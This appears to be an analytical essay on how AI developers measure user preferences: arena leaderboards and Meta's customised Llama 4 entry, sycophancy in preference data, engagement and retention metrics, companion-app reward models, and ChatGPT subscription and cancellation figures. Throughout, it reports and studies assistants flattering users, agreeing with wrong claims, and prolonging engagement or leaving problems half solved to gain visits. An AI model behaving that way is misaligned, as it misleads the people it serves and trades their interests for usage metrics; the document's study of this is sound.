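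In April 2025 Meta released a family of models called Llama 4. The arena ranked "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had customised to win human votes. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the rules was not what they expected from a developer. They added the public version to the arena and announced a change to their policies.

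The voters in this case may well have preferred the experimental model's answers, but anyone using the ranking to choose a model could not download the one that had received the score.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the arena's own practices distorted the ranking. They examined two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had entered some of its own models in the arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the arena showed a Cohere model to voters less often than its competitors' models.

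"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes the arena's private testing, which let some companies test many unreleased versions at once and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

If all 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tested only one version would get a score that was right on average. Fresh votes on the winner would remove the error, but if the versions really differed, the company would still have learned which style voters like best. Singh and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to test models in private, but they propose a published limit on the number of versions, for example three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores.

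The researchers also found that the arena gave some companies far more data than others. OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data because their models took part in so many comparisons, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. When they raised the share of arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made up of prompts from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that arena data helps with arena-style prompts, but the experiment didn't measure how many places a company would gain in the live ranking or whether the model improved at anything else.

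The arena had also silently stopped using 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the scores, because the Bradley-Terry model uses shared opponents to compare models that were never paired. If visitors start to ask different questions after a model is removed, its old results no longer show how it would perform.

Singh and colleagues had raised the unequal treatment with the organisers in November 2024. The following month, the organisers published a policy committing to show models at consistent rates. The researchers think their questions helped prompt the policy, but they report that the differences continued, so they carried out the full study.

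### Discounting length and style

Even under fair rules, developers could still adapt their models to what voters like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the arena. For instance, if voters tend to pick longer answers with headings and bullet points, a developer can climb the ranking by making its model write that way.

The Bradley-Terry formula can be adjusted for answer length. The analyst uses comparisons across all models to estimate both a score for each model and how many points a difference in length adds. Suppose model A leads model B by 100 points and its answers are typically 200 words longer. If 200 extra words add 60 points, A would lead by only 40 points at equal length, and its expected share of wins would fall from 64% to 56%.

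The correction discounts useful explanation along with padding, since some answers are longer because they explain something the voter needed to know. It also adjusts only for the habits that the analyst has thought to measure. An analyst can easily count words and headings, but would have to recognise flattery before discounting it.

### Whether voters reward flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of what makes people prefer one response to another. It used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the better of two responses. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the chance that a person would prefer a response, holding the others equal.

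People were more likely to choose responses that matched their beliefs and preferences, and this match was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. Truthfulness helped too. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but a model that wins 56% of its comparisons instead of 50% gains about 42 points on the arena's scale.

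Training can increase or reduce such an advantage. When Sharma and colleagues selected or trained responses to score well on the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this happened because the reward model favours several qualities at once.

But agreeing with a user is not always a fault, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the user's claim as well as the response. A language model classified each claim, for instance as valid, contested or invalid, and rated the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched those of human experts in about 92% of the examples the experts checked.

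The researchers applied this method to 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose among four responses. In the table, a 10-point gap means that people preferred the more agreeable response 10 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
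| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest partly because the two responses were often equally agreeable, as they were in 51.8% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. The preferred response was more agreeable in 28.4% and less agreeable in 19.8%, so when the responses differed, voters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. The figure is also 59% for HH-RLHF, but 52% for Community Alignment.

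Much of this preference was for agreement with people who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But they warn that a model trained on many examples in which agreement was correct may learn that agreement in general earns a reward, and then agree with people who are wrong.

The result for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. In these cases the assistant should disagree with the user, for example with a man who insists he was right to read his sister's diary. The gap here was 23.4 points, the largest in the table. The researchers report only categories with more than 100 examples. If this one had barely more than that, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so the true gap could be much smaller, but chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. Arena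 voters also leaned more towards agreement when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8). In HH-RLHF, the gap shrank from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes.

The way the choices were collected may explain some of these differences. The man with the diary is a real visitor to the arena defending his own conduct, and he votes for the answer he likes. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF only imagined making the requests, so a correction didn't embarrass them. Community Alignment was designed to study people's differing values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its participants may have thought about values more deliberately as they chose. The comparison can't prove this, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. But if the researchers are right, a developer could reduce the reward for flattery by changing whom it asks and what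 it asks them to judge, even if users still like agreement as much as before.

People with a personal interest in the answer know their own circumstances, which was Hayek's reason for trusting the person on the spot, but they are also easier for an assistant to flatter than an outsider is. The outsider, however, may not know that the sister had asked her brother to read the diary.

### The five questions

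Side-by-side choices come from ChatGPT users who answer when the program shows them two responses, and from arena visitors trying out models. Choosing is free, but they have to read two answers instead of one. Arena voters lose nothing by voting carelessly, since the vote doesn't commit anyone to using the winner.

Voters normally choose before they have acted on either answer, so they may have no way of noticing that a booking hasn't gone through when an assistant confidently says it has. Arena has begun to look beyond first impressions with a new ranking, which UA.News reports covers unauthorised actions, invented sources and false claims to have completed a task.

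Each choice compares two responses, and the ranking combines thousands of these choices to rate each model. The ranking measures little about the product around the model, such as its price or the information it keeps about a user from earlier conversations.

The assistant can influence the choice through flattery, just as it can influence a thumbs rating, but a second response offers some protection. If the job applicant sees one answer that praises his letter and another that mentions the missing driving licence, he learns the fact he needed and may well choose the second. He loses that protection if both answers praise the letter and leave out the licence, which may happen when a developer compares two versions of a model it has already trained to please.

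## Return visits, time spent and A/B tests

Most users ignore requests for ratings or votes. Developers can measure return visits without asking, because their servers record the account, the time and the messages whenever someone uses the assistant. Usage logs therefore also cover people who never rate or vote.

Companies condense these logs into a few numbers. Daily active users are the people who used the product on a given day, and weekly active users are those who used it at least once in seven days. If 700 people each visit once a week, spread evenly across the days, the product has 700 weekly users but 100 daily ones. If they all start visiting every day, the daily number rises to 700 and the weekly number stays the same.

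Developers measure retention over different periods. Meta's researchers counted people who were active at any time between days 8 and 14. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a study from the companion app Chai, counted only those who came back on exactly the thirtieth day, so someone who chatted on days 29 and 31 didn't count. The study measured conversation length as the number of messages a user sends in one session. A conversation may be long because a novelist is enjoying the work on a chapter, or because an accountant has had to correct the same formula six times.

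### How many users a test needs

In an A/B test, the two groups' retention will differ slightly by chance even if both versions are equally good. Suppose 40% of users return under the current version and 40.5% under the new one. With 1,000 users in each group, chance typically moves the measured difference by about 2.2 percentage points either way, enough to hide the half-point gain.

Statisticians conventionally accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists, which they call the significance level. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about, which they call power. The number of users this takes is approximately:

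users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × r × (1 − r) ÷ d²

Here r is the current retention rate and d is the change the developer wants to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With r = 0.4 and d = 0.005, the result is 2 × 7.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.000025, or about 150,000 users in each group. Because d is squared, halving it quadruples the number of users needed.

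| Change in retention, from 40% | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,400 |
| 1 point | 38,000 |
| 0.5 points | 150,000 |
| 0.25 points | 600,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.8 million |

A difference of half a percentage point is worth detecting because it amounts to 500,000 people among 100 million new users. OpenAI can easily recruit 300,000 people for a test, but a developer that gains 20,000 new users a week would need 15 weeks to fill both groups, and would then have to wait until the last of them had used the product for long enough.

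Testing many versions also produces false positives. If a developer tries 40 changes that have no effect, about two will still show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, and one of those will probably look like an improvement.

Retention is even harder to use in training. A reward signal has to score individual responses, but a user who receives 60 responses in a week and never comes back provides only one piece of information about all of them. The user may have left because one answer was bad, or because they had finished an essay and needed nothing more. Han and colleagues could predict several signals besides hearts from an assistant's responses, but they warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. Developers are therefore likely to train on a faster signal and to use retention, if at all, to choose between finished versions.

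### Why OpenAI tracks return visits

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Until then, OpenAI had judged its work by whether its demonstrations impressed people, and some colleagues objected, asking why it would matter if anyone used the product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, when OpenAI gave all users a version of GPT-4o that did well on it, then had to withdraw that version.

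OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This argument is reasonable, since most users pay nothing, have no contract and can easily leave an assistant that does nothing for them. But it supports only the claim that people who return find some use in the product. It doesn't follow that an assistant is more useful because people open it twice as often.

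Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet this goal by attracting new people or by getting existing weekly users to open the app on more days. If existing users opened it on more days, the reason might be better answers, habit or needing more visits to finish the same task.

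### Training a companion app to keep people talking

Chai Research ran an app in which people chatted with characters that acted as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. Irvine and colleagues argued that the critical property to optimise in such chatbots is how engaging and entertaining they are. They regarded retention as the overall goal, but measuring it took 30 days and required the same users to stay with the same chatbot throughout, so they trained a reward model on what users did immediately after a response.

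The researchers labelled a response as good if the user kept talking, if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different response, or if both were true. They didn't retrain the chatbot. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the reward model chose the one to send. In a 30-day test, the researchers compared chatbots using three different reward models with a chatbot that had none.

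| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%.

Training for longer conversations lengthened them most but raised retention least. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. The margins of error are about 4.5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), which analyses use of an earlier chatbot called Zo, similarly found that people who had very long sessions had fewer of them, and that the most frequent users had shorter sessions.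 This is only a correlation, but it is another reason not to treat time spent and return visits as the same signal.

Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When Chai delayed every reply by one second, conversations became about 3% shorter.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. Their experiments show that a developer can increase both, but the researchers didn't examine whether the extra time benefited users.

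### An impulsive and a reflective self

People sometimes keep using a product and regret it later. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this by dividing a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. They had social media in mind, where people scroll through one item after another. They assume the company wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users' behaviour rather than from putting profit first.

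The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W to the user elsewhere. The impulsive self finds each item tempting with probability p, called "moreishness". After a tempting item, the user moves on to the next without considering whether to stop, so the reflective self can end the session only after an item that isn't tempting.

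On average, the reflective self stays interested for 1 ÷ (1 − q) items. Temptation then holds the user for another p ÷ (1 − p) items, which bring no value and still take time. This gives two formulas:

average items per session = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

average net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the net value would be negative. The table shows some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

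| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Much more tempting | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A company that looks only at session length would see a rise from four items to seven as an improvement, even though the user now gets a quarter of the original value. Making the content more interesting also lengthens sessions, but it benefits the user. The company can't tell from session length which has happened. If it keeps making the content more tempting, sessions grow longer until users suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

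Temptation can sometimes benefit the user in this model. Suppose that more tempting items are also more valuable, so that v is 2 + p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then increases the session from 4 items to 5 and the net value from 4 to 5. Raising p to 0.75 increases the session to 7 items but reduces the net value to 4. Longer sessions therefore indicate more value to the user only up to a point, and the company needs other evidence to know where that point is.

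An assistant differs from a feed in that the user normally has to write the next message. But if every answer ends with an offer to do more, the user only has to type "yes".

In the model, a return visit is better evidence than a long session because the reflective self decides whether to return. This assumes that people open an app deliberately rather than out of habit, and that they correctly judge what they get from it. The job applicant whose letter omits his driving licence doesn't know that the advice was bad, so he might go back for more even on reflection, with no lapse of self-control.

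### One visit or four

An assistant can also gain visits by taking longer to solve a problem. Suppose a user's washing machine won't drain. Assistant A helps the user find the blocked filter in one visit. Assistant B suggests one possible cause at a time, so the user needs four visits on four different days. If solving the problem is worth an hour to the user and each visit takes ten minutes, the user ends up 50 minutes better off with A and only 20 with B.

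In the first month, A averages 1,000 users a day and B averages 4,000. B probably also has better retention between days 8 and 14, because some of its users are still trying to fix their machines, while A's users have no reason to come back. A developer that ran a two-week A/B test would choose B.

Now suppose that after six months 80% of A's users still bring it their problems, but only 20% of B's do. A has 24,000 monthly users and B has 6,000, but each has 800 users a day because B's remaining users still need four visits for every problem. The developer would see the difference only in the monthly figure.

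The long test helps only because people in this example realise that B is slow. If they believed instead that washing machines were hard to repair, they might keep using B.

### What Google learned from longer tests

Retention still has an advantage over ratings. A person who rates an answer highly and later discovers it was wrong is unlikely to go back and change the rating, but may well use the assistant less.

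Google's experiments with search advertising suggest that users' slow reactions to a change can be measured and can change a company's decisions. Showing more ads may increase clicks at first, but people who have seen many poor ads gradually become less willing to click on any. An ordinary A/B test mixes this gradual change with the immediate effect of having more ads on the page.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated users' immediate response to advertising from changes in their habits. They showed two groups different advertising, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same pages. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier. To track the change as it happened, the researchers also showed the new advertising to a newly selected set of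 users each day. These people were used to the old advertising, so comparing them with the group that had seen the new kind for weeks showed how much that group's habits had changed.

Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. A company relying on short tests might have concluded that showing more advertisements would increase its revenue.

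These experiments measured clicks on advertisements, not return visits to Google, so they support the case for retention only by analogy. The analogy is also weaker for assistants, because people see within seconds that an advertisement has led them to a useless page but may not find out for months, if ever, that an assistant's advice was poor.

A developer could still borrow the design by giving one group a more flattering assistant for three months, then giving everyone the same version and comparing how often the two groups consult it. This would help separate the lasting effect of flattery on people's habits from the pleasure of being flattered at the time. The developer would learn more by also asking both groups how their decisions had turned out.

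### The people who use ChatGPT most

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how ChatGPT affects people emotionally. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), surveyed users of Advanced Voice Mode, who talk to ChatGPT aloud. Of the 4,076 responses, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most of them didn't, and the differences between the groups were small. The survey asked mainly how people saw ChatGPT, so it can't show whether heavy use was good for them. People also chose whether to answer, so those who did may differ from other users.

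The second study was an experiment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

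Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use. These results adjust for age, gender and scores on the same measures at or near the start. Phang and colleagues also divided participants into ten groups by total use. In the group that used ChatGPT most, socialising fell significantly, while dependence and compulsive use rose significantly.

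This doesn't show that the extra time harmed them, because the researchers didn't assign people to spend more or less time. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with the MIT Media Lab, describes the link between extended use and worse outcomes as a correlation and notes that the findings had not yet been peer-reviewed.

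The random assignment does allow conclusions about voice and topic, although the many dropouts make these less certain. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day on ChatGPT, compared with 4.35 minutes for text, so the voice probably made people spend more time. Yet OpenAI reports that the engaging voice didn't lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. If every extra minute did harm, the group that spent the most time might be expected to fare worst, but a difference of less than two minutes a day may be too small to show this.

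Fang and colleagues found that people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. This adjustment complicates the comparison because voice changed how much time people spent. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but because the study had no group without a chatbot, the researchers can't rule out that holidays or the season caused both changes.

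The participants may also differ from the heaviest users outside the experiment. They received $100 for finishing, and even the heaviest ChatGPT user among them averaged under 28 minutes a day.

The correlation between heavy use and loneliness matters to a developer choosing a measure of success, even if heavy use harms nobody. Lonely people may turn to ChatGPT more, and it may comfort them. Total time spent would still give the most weight to people who were doing badly, and it could rise as easily because more users were lonely as because the assistant had improved.

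### The five questions

Usage logs include everyone who uses an assistant, even people who never rate or vote. Retention counts a person who asked one question the same as a person who talked for hours, while total time mostly reflects the heaviest users. Returning to an assistant and spending time with it both take more of the user's time than a click, though people may hardly notice this once opening the app has become a habit.

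A return visit often comes after at least some of the consequences of the assistant's help. Ten days after sending his letter, the job applicant may know that he didn't get an interview. But he may still be waiting for a reply, or may blame the job market. The length of the original conversation can't reflect any of this, because the conversation ended before he sent the letter.

Whether users return depends on the whole product, including its price, speed and memory of earlier conversations. A developer can link a change in retention to a new model by running an A/B test in which only the model differs, but the test doesn't identify which of the model's behaviors caused the change.

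An assistant can influence return visits and time spent by solving problems well, leaving them half solved, offering to continue or keeping a lonely person company. Flattery can also influence them, at least until the user connects it with a bad result. An applicant who mainly remembers how encouraging the assistant was about his letter may bring it his next one too.

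## Subscriptions, cancellations and switching between assistants

Returning to an assistant takes a user a few minutes. Subscribing also costs $20 a month, and cancelling means losing a service the user had thought worth paying for. Because money is involved, subscriptions and cancellations are less likely to be careless than clicks, but most users never provide either signal.

### What the companies disclose

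ChatGPT had roughly 100 million paying customers in November 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). In February, OpenAI had reported 50 million subscribers and 9 million paying business accounts among more than 900 million weekly users, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). Together, those 59 million were about 6.6% of weekly users. The November total also includes businesses, so the number of paying customers rose by about 70% rather than doubling. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, according to Mediasat. Neither company has said how many of its customers are consumers and how many are businesses.

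*Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (Frommer, 2026) uses figures from Consumer Edge, a firm that tracks US card purchases. In March 2026, OpenAI had about five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic, but the average customer spent $22 with OpenAI and $63 with Anthropic. Frommer infers that Claude's customers more often choose plans at $100 or $200, or pay for extra use. A minority of customers could account for the difference. If every Claude customer paid either $20 or $200, the average would reach $63 with only 24% paying $200.

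Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish its consumer churn, or the share of its subscribers who also use a rival. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that ChatGPT keeps new sign-ups better than Claude and that the gap is closing, but gives no rates. Subscriber totals can't replace these rates, because a company that gains 3 million subscribers and loses 1 million grows by the same amount as one that gains 6 million and loses 4 million, although the second has many more dissatisfied customers.

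### How a fee hides a dislike

Suppose a translator values her assistant's abilities at $35 a month and would pay $8 a month to avoid its flattery. A candid rival charges the same fee but is slightly less capable.

| Monthly value to the translator | Her assistant | Candid rival |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | $35 | $30 |
| Dislike of flattery | −$8 | $0 |
| Fee | −$20 | −$20 |
| What she gains overall | $7 | $10 |

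Without a rival, she would keep her subscription, and the developer would receive the same $20 from her as from someone who loves flattery. The rival would make her $3 a month better off. If she thinks only about the coming month, she will switch only if she values the time and trouble of switching at less than $3. If she expects to use the rival for a year, that limit rises to $36. If she does switch, her old developer sees one lost subscriber and may conclude that the rival translates better.

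People choose assistants for reasons unrelated to what the model writes. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) survey, ChatGPT users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important reasons for adopting it than better output.

Usage limits can also distort how users judge a model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release in its data to draw a negative reaction. Anthropic had announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before the release and introduced them about three weeks after it. Many of the complaints were about the limits, so sentiment fell partly because users were getting less for the same money.

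OpenAI's subscribers had a similar experience in November 2026. Malik's *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage* reports that some reached their limits on GPT-6.2 Astra 40% faster after OpenAI corrected a billing error. Those of them who used up their allowance got about 29% less work for the same fee, although the model had not changed.

Even people close to a company may struggle to explain its revenue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2, but Malik dates that launch to 17 November, so it can hardly explain the first seven weeks of the stall.

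### What makes switching costly

A user who leaves an assistant may lose a history that took months to build. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations and stored facts about the user, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025). A translator who has told ChatGPT her clients' preferences would have to explain them again to a new assistant. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that when people began leaving ChatGPT in March 2026, analysts advised them to download their conversations first.

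Assistants that act for the user may make switching harder. OpenAI's "dots" are agents that monitor connected email and calendars without being asked. Mediasat reports that they can also sign in to websites with saved passwords and, for some US subscribers, pay for purchases that the user confirms. Anyone who leaves has to set all this up again elsewhere or do without it.

Habit also makes switching harder, because people who always open the same app rarely compare it with others. The translator has to find out that the rival is candid before she can prefer it.

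Developers can make switching easier for a competitor's users. Anthropic introduced a way to import memories into Claude. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) suggests this may have helped it win subscribers. Free plans also let people try a rival before they cancel a subscription.

They may then keep both. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed posts from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users said that Claude or Gemini had criticised work that ChatGPT praised. The study doesn't measure how common this was. But if the translator takes her difficult drafts to Claude and keeps ChatGPT for everything else, OpenAI's subscriber count stays the same even though she has partly left.

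### Spence and the customer about to leave

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) why a company may neglect what most of its customers want. He considered a company that charges everyone the same price and decides how good to make its product. If it makes a small improvement, it can raise the price only by what the customer closest to leaving would pay for that improvement. Any larger increase would drive that customer away. With the number of customers held constant, this gives two different totals:

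extra revenue = number of customers × value of the improvement to the customer closest to leaving

extra benefit = number of customers × value of the improvement to the average customer

The company considers only the revenue from the improvement minus its cost. It has too little reason to make the improvement if the customer closest to leaving cares less about it than the average customer does, and too much reason if that customer cares more.

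The problem also arises when the fee stays fixed. Ten subscribers might each pay $20 a month for a flattering assistant. Nine would each gain $10 a month from candour and would stay either way, but the tenth would leave if the assistant became candid.

revenue with flattery: 10 × $20 = $200

revenue with candour: 9 × $20 = $180

Candour would be worth $90 a month to the nine, but the company earns $20 more from flattery. It could become candid, raise the fee to $25 and collect $225, and the nine would still be better off than before. But to risk that, it would need to know how much they valued candour, which it can't learn from their payments.

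If the tenth subscriber were instead about to leave because of the flattery, the developer would earn more by making the assistant candid. Spence's result therefore implies that whether flattery raises subscription revenue depends on the few subscribers close to cancelling, who may want something quite different from the rest.

A developer can avoid part of this conflict by letting people choose the assistant's personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT customers can select options such as "candid" or "friendly". This might keep the tenth subscriber without imposing flattery on the other nine. But because the settings cost the same, choices between them don't show how much anyone values candour. A user may also choose the friendlier setting because it is pleasant and never learn what the assistant would have pointed out in the candid one.

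### What a cancellation leaves out

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) compares two ways dissatisfied customers can respond, exit and voice. Exit is simple, since a customer either leaves or stays. Voice ranges from mild grumbling to organised protest and takes more effort, but a person who complains can explain what went wrong and how to fix it. The translator could tell the developer that she wants the same assistant without the compliments, whereas her cancellation wouldn't show that she dislikes the compliments or that she wants the rest to stay the same.

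Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman worried that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, so the company no longer hears their complaints. Suppose that 80 of 100 users like an assistant's answers and 20 object to its flattery. If ten of the objectors leave, the share who approve rises from 80% to 89%. A developer that tracks only satisfaction might think the assistant had improved, even though it hadn't changed.

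A company can lose customers without losing sales. Hirschman described competitors that keep picking up one another's disappointed customers. If 1,000 people switch from assistant A to B because A flatters them, and 1,000 switch from B to A for the same reason, neither company's customer total changes. Both would need to look at churn and ask the people who left why they did.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

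In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users complained that the new model was colder. According to the article that Low reproduced, one told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a public question session that people's strong bonds with GPT-4o were "a measure of success". Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some Plus and Pro subscribers had told it that they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Cancellations alone would not have shown which of these reasons a subscriber had. OpenAI doesn't report how many people cancelled, so it isn't clear how much revenue was at risk, but it restored the model only for paying users, who could cancel.

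The protesters had used both models and could explain what they missed, so their complaints are better evidence of considered wants than a click on one response. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. A user might notice the loss of warmth immediately but never see this improvement.

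OpenAI continued to respond to the complaints. In October 2025 Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could have more of the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o, and would act like a friend only if the user wanted it to (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 29 January 2026 it announced that these improvements were in place and that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

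The 0.1% figure may understate demand. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) explains that only paying subscribers could use the model menu. If OpenAI's total included free users and 6.6% of that total were paying, 0.1% of everyone would be about 1.5% of those who could choose a model. That share would be lower if subscribers use ChatGPT on more days than other people do. Anyone who used GPT-4o only on Sundays would also be missing from the daily count on the other six days.

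Even so, most people who could have chosen GPT-4o evidently didn't. Some may have come to prefer its successors, while others may have just stayed with the default model. Daily use also doesn't show how much the remaining users cared. Among 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people, and protests by some of them had already brought the model back once.

### The cancellations of early 2026

In early February 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) describes it as a political and ethical protest unrelated to the retirement of GPT-4o. Financial News' *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026) traces its growth to OpenAI executives' donations to a political group supporting Donald Trump, and to reports that US immigration authorities were using tools built on ChatGPT's technology.

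The campaign grew after 27 February, when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let Claude be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic lost the contract, with restrictions similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

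Lee published figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower for the days that followed.

| ChatGPT app in the United States | Change |
|---|---|
| Uninstalls on 28 February, compared with the day before | +295% |
| Average daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March, compared with the previous 30 days | +200% |
| One-star reviews on 28 February, compared with the day before | +775% |
| Daily users on 28 February, compared with the day before | −13% |
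| Daily users on 1 March, compared with the previous week | −2% |

The large percentages don't show how many people left. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, tripling that rate for four days would mean an extra eight deletions per 1,000 users. Deleting the app also doesn't necessarily cancel a subscription. The 13% fall occurred on a Saturday, when fewer people may use ChatGPT for work, and the weekly comparison shows a much smaller decline.

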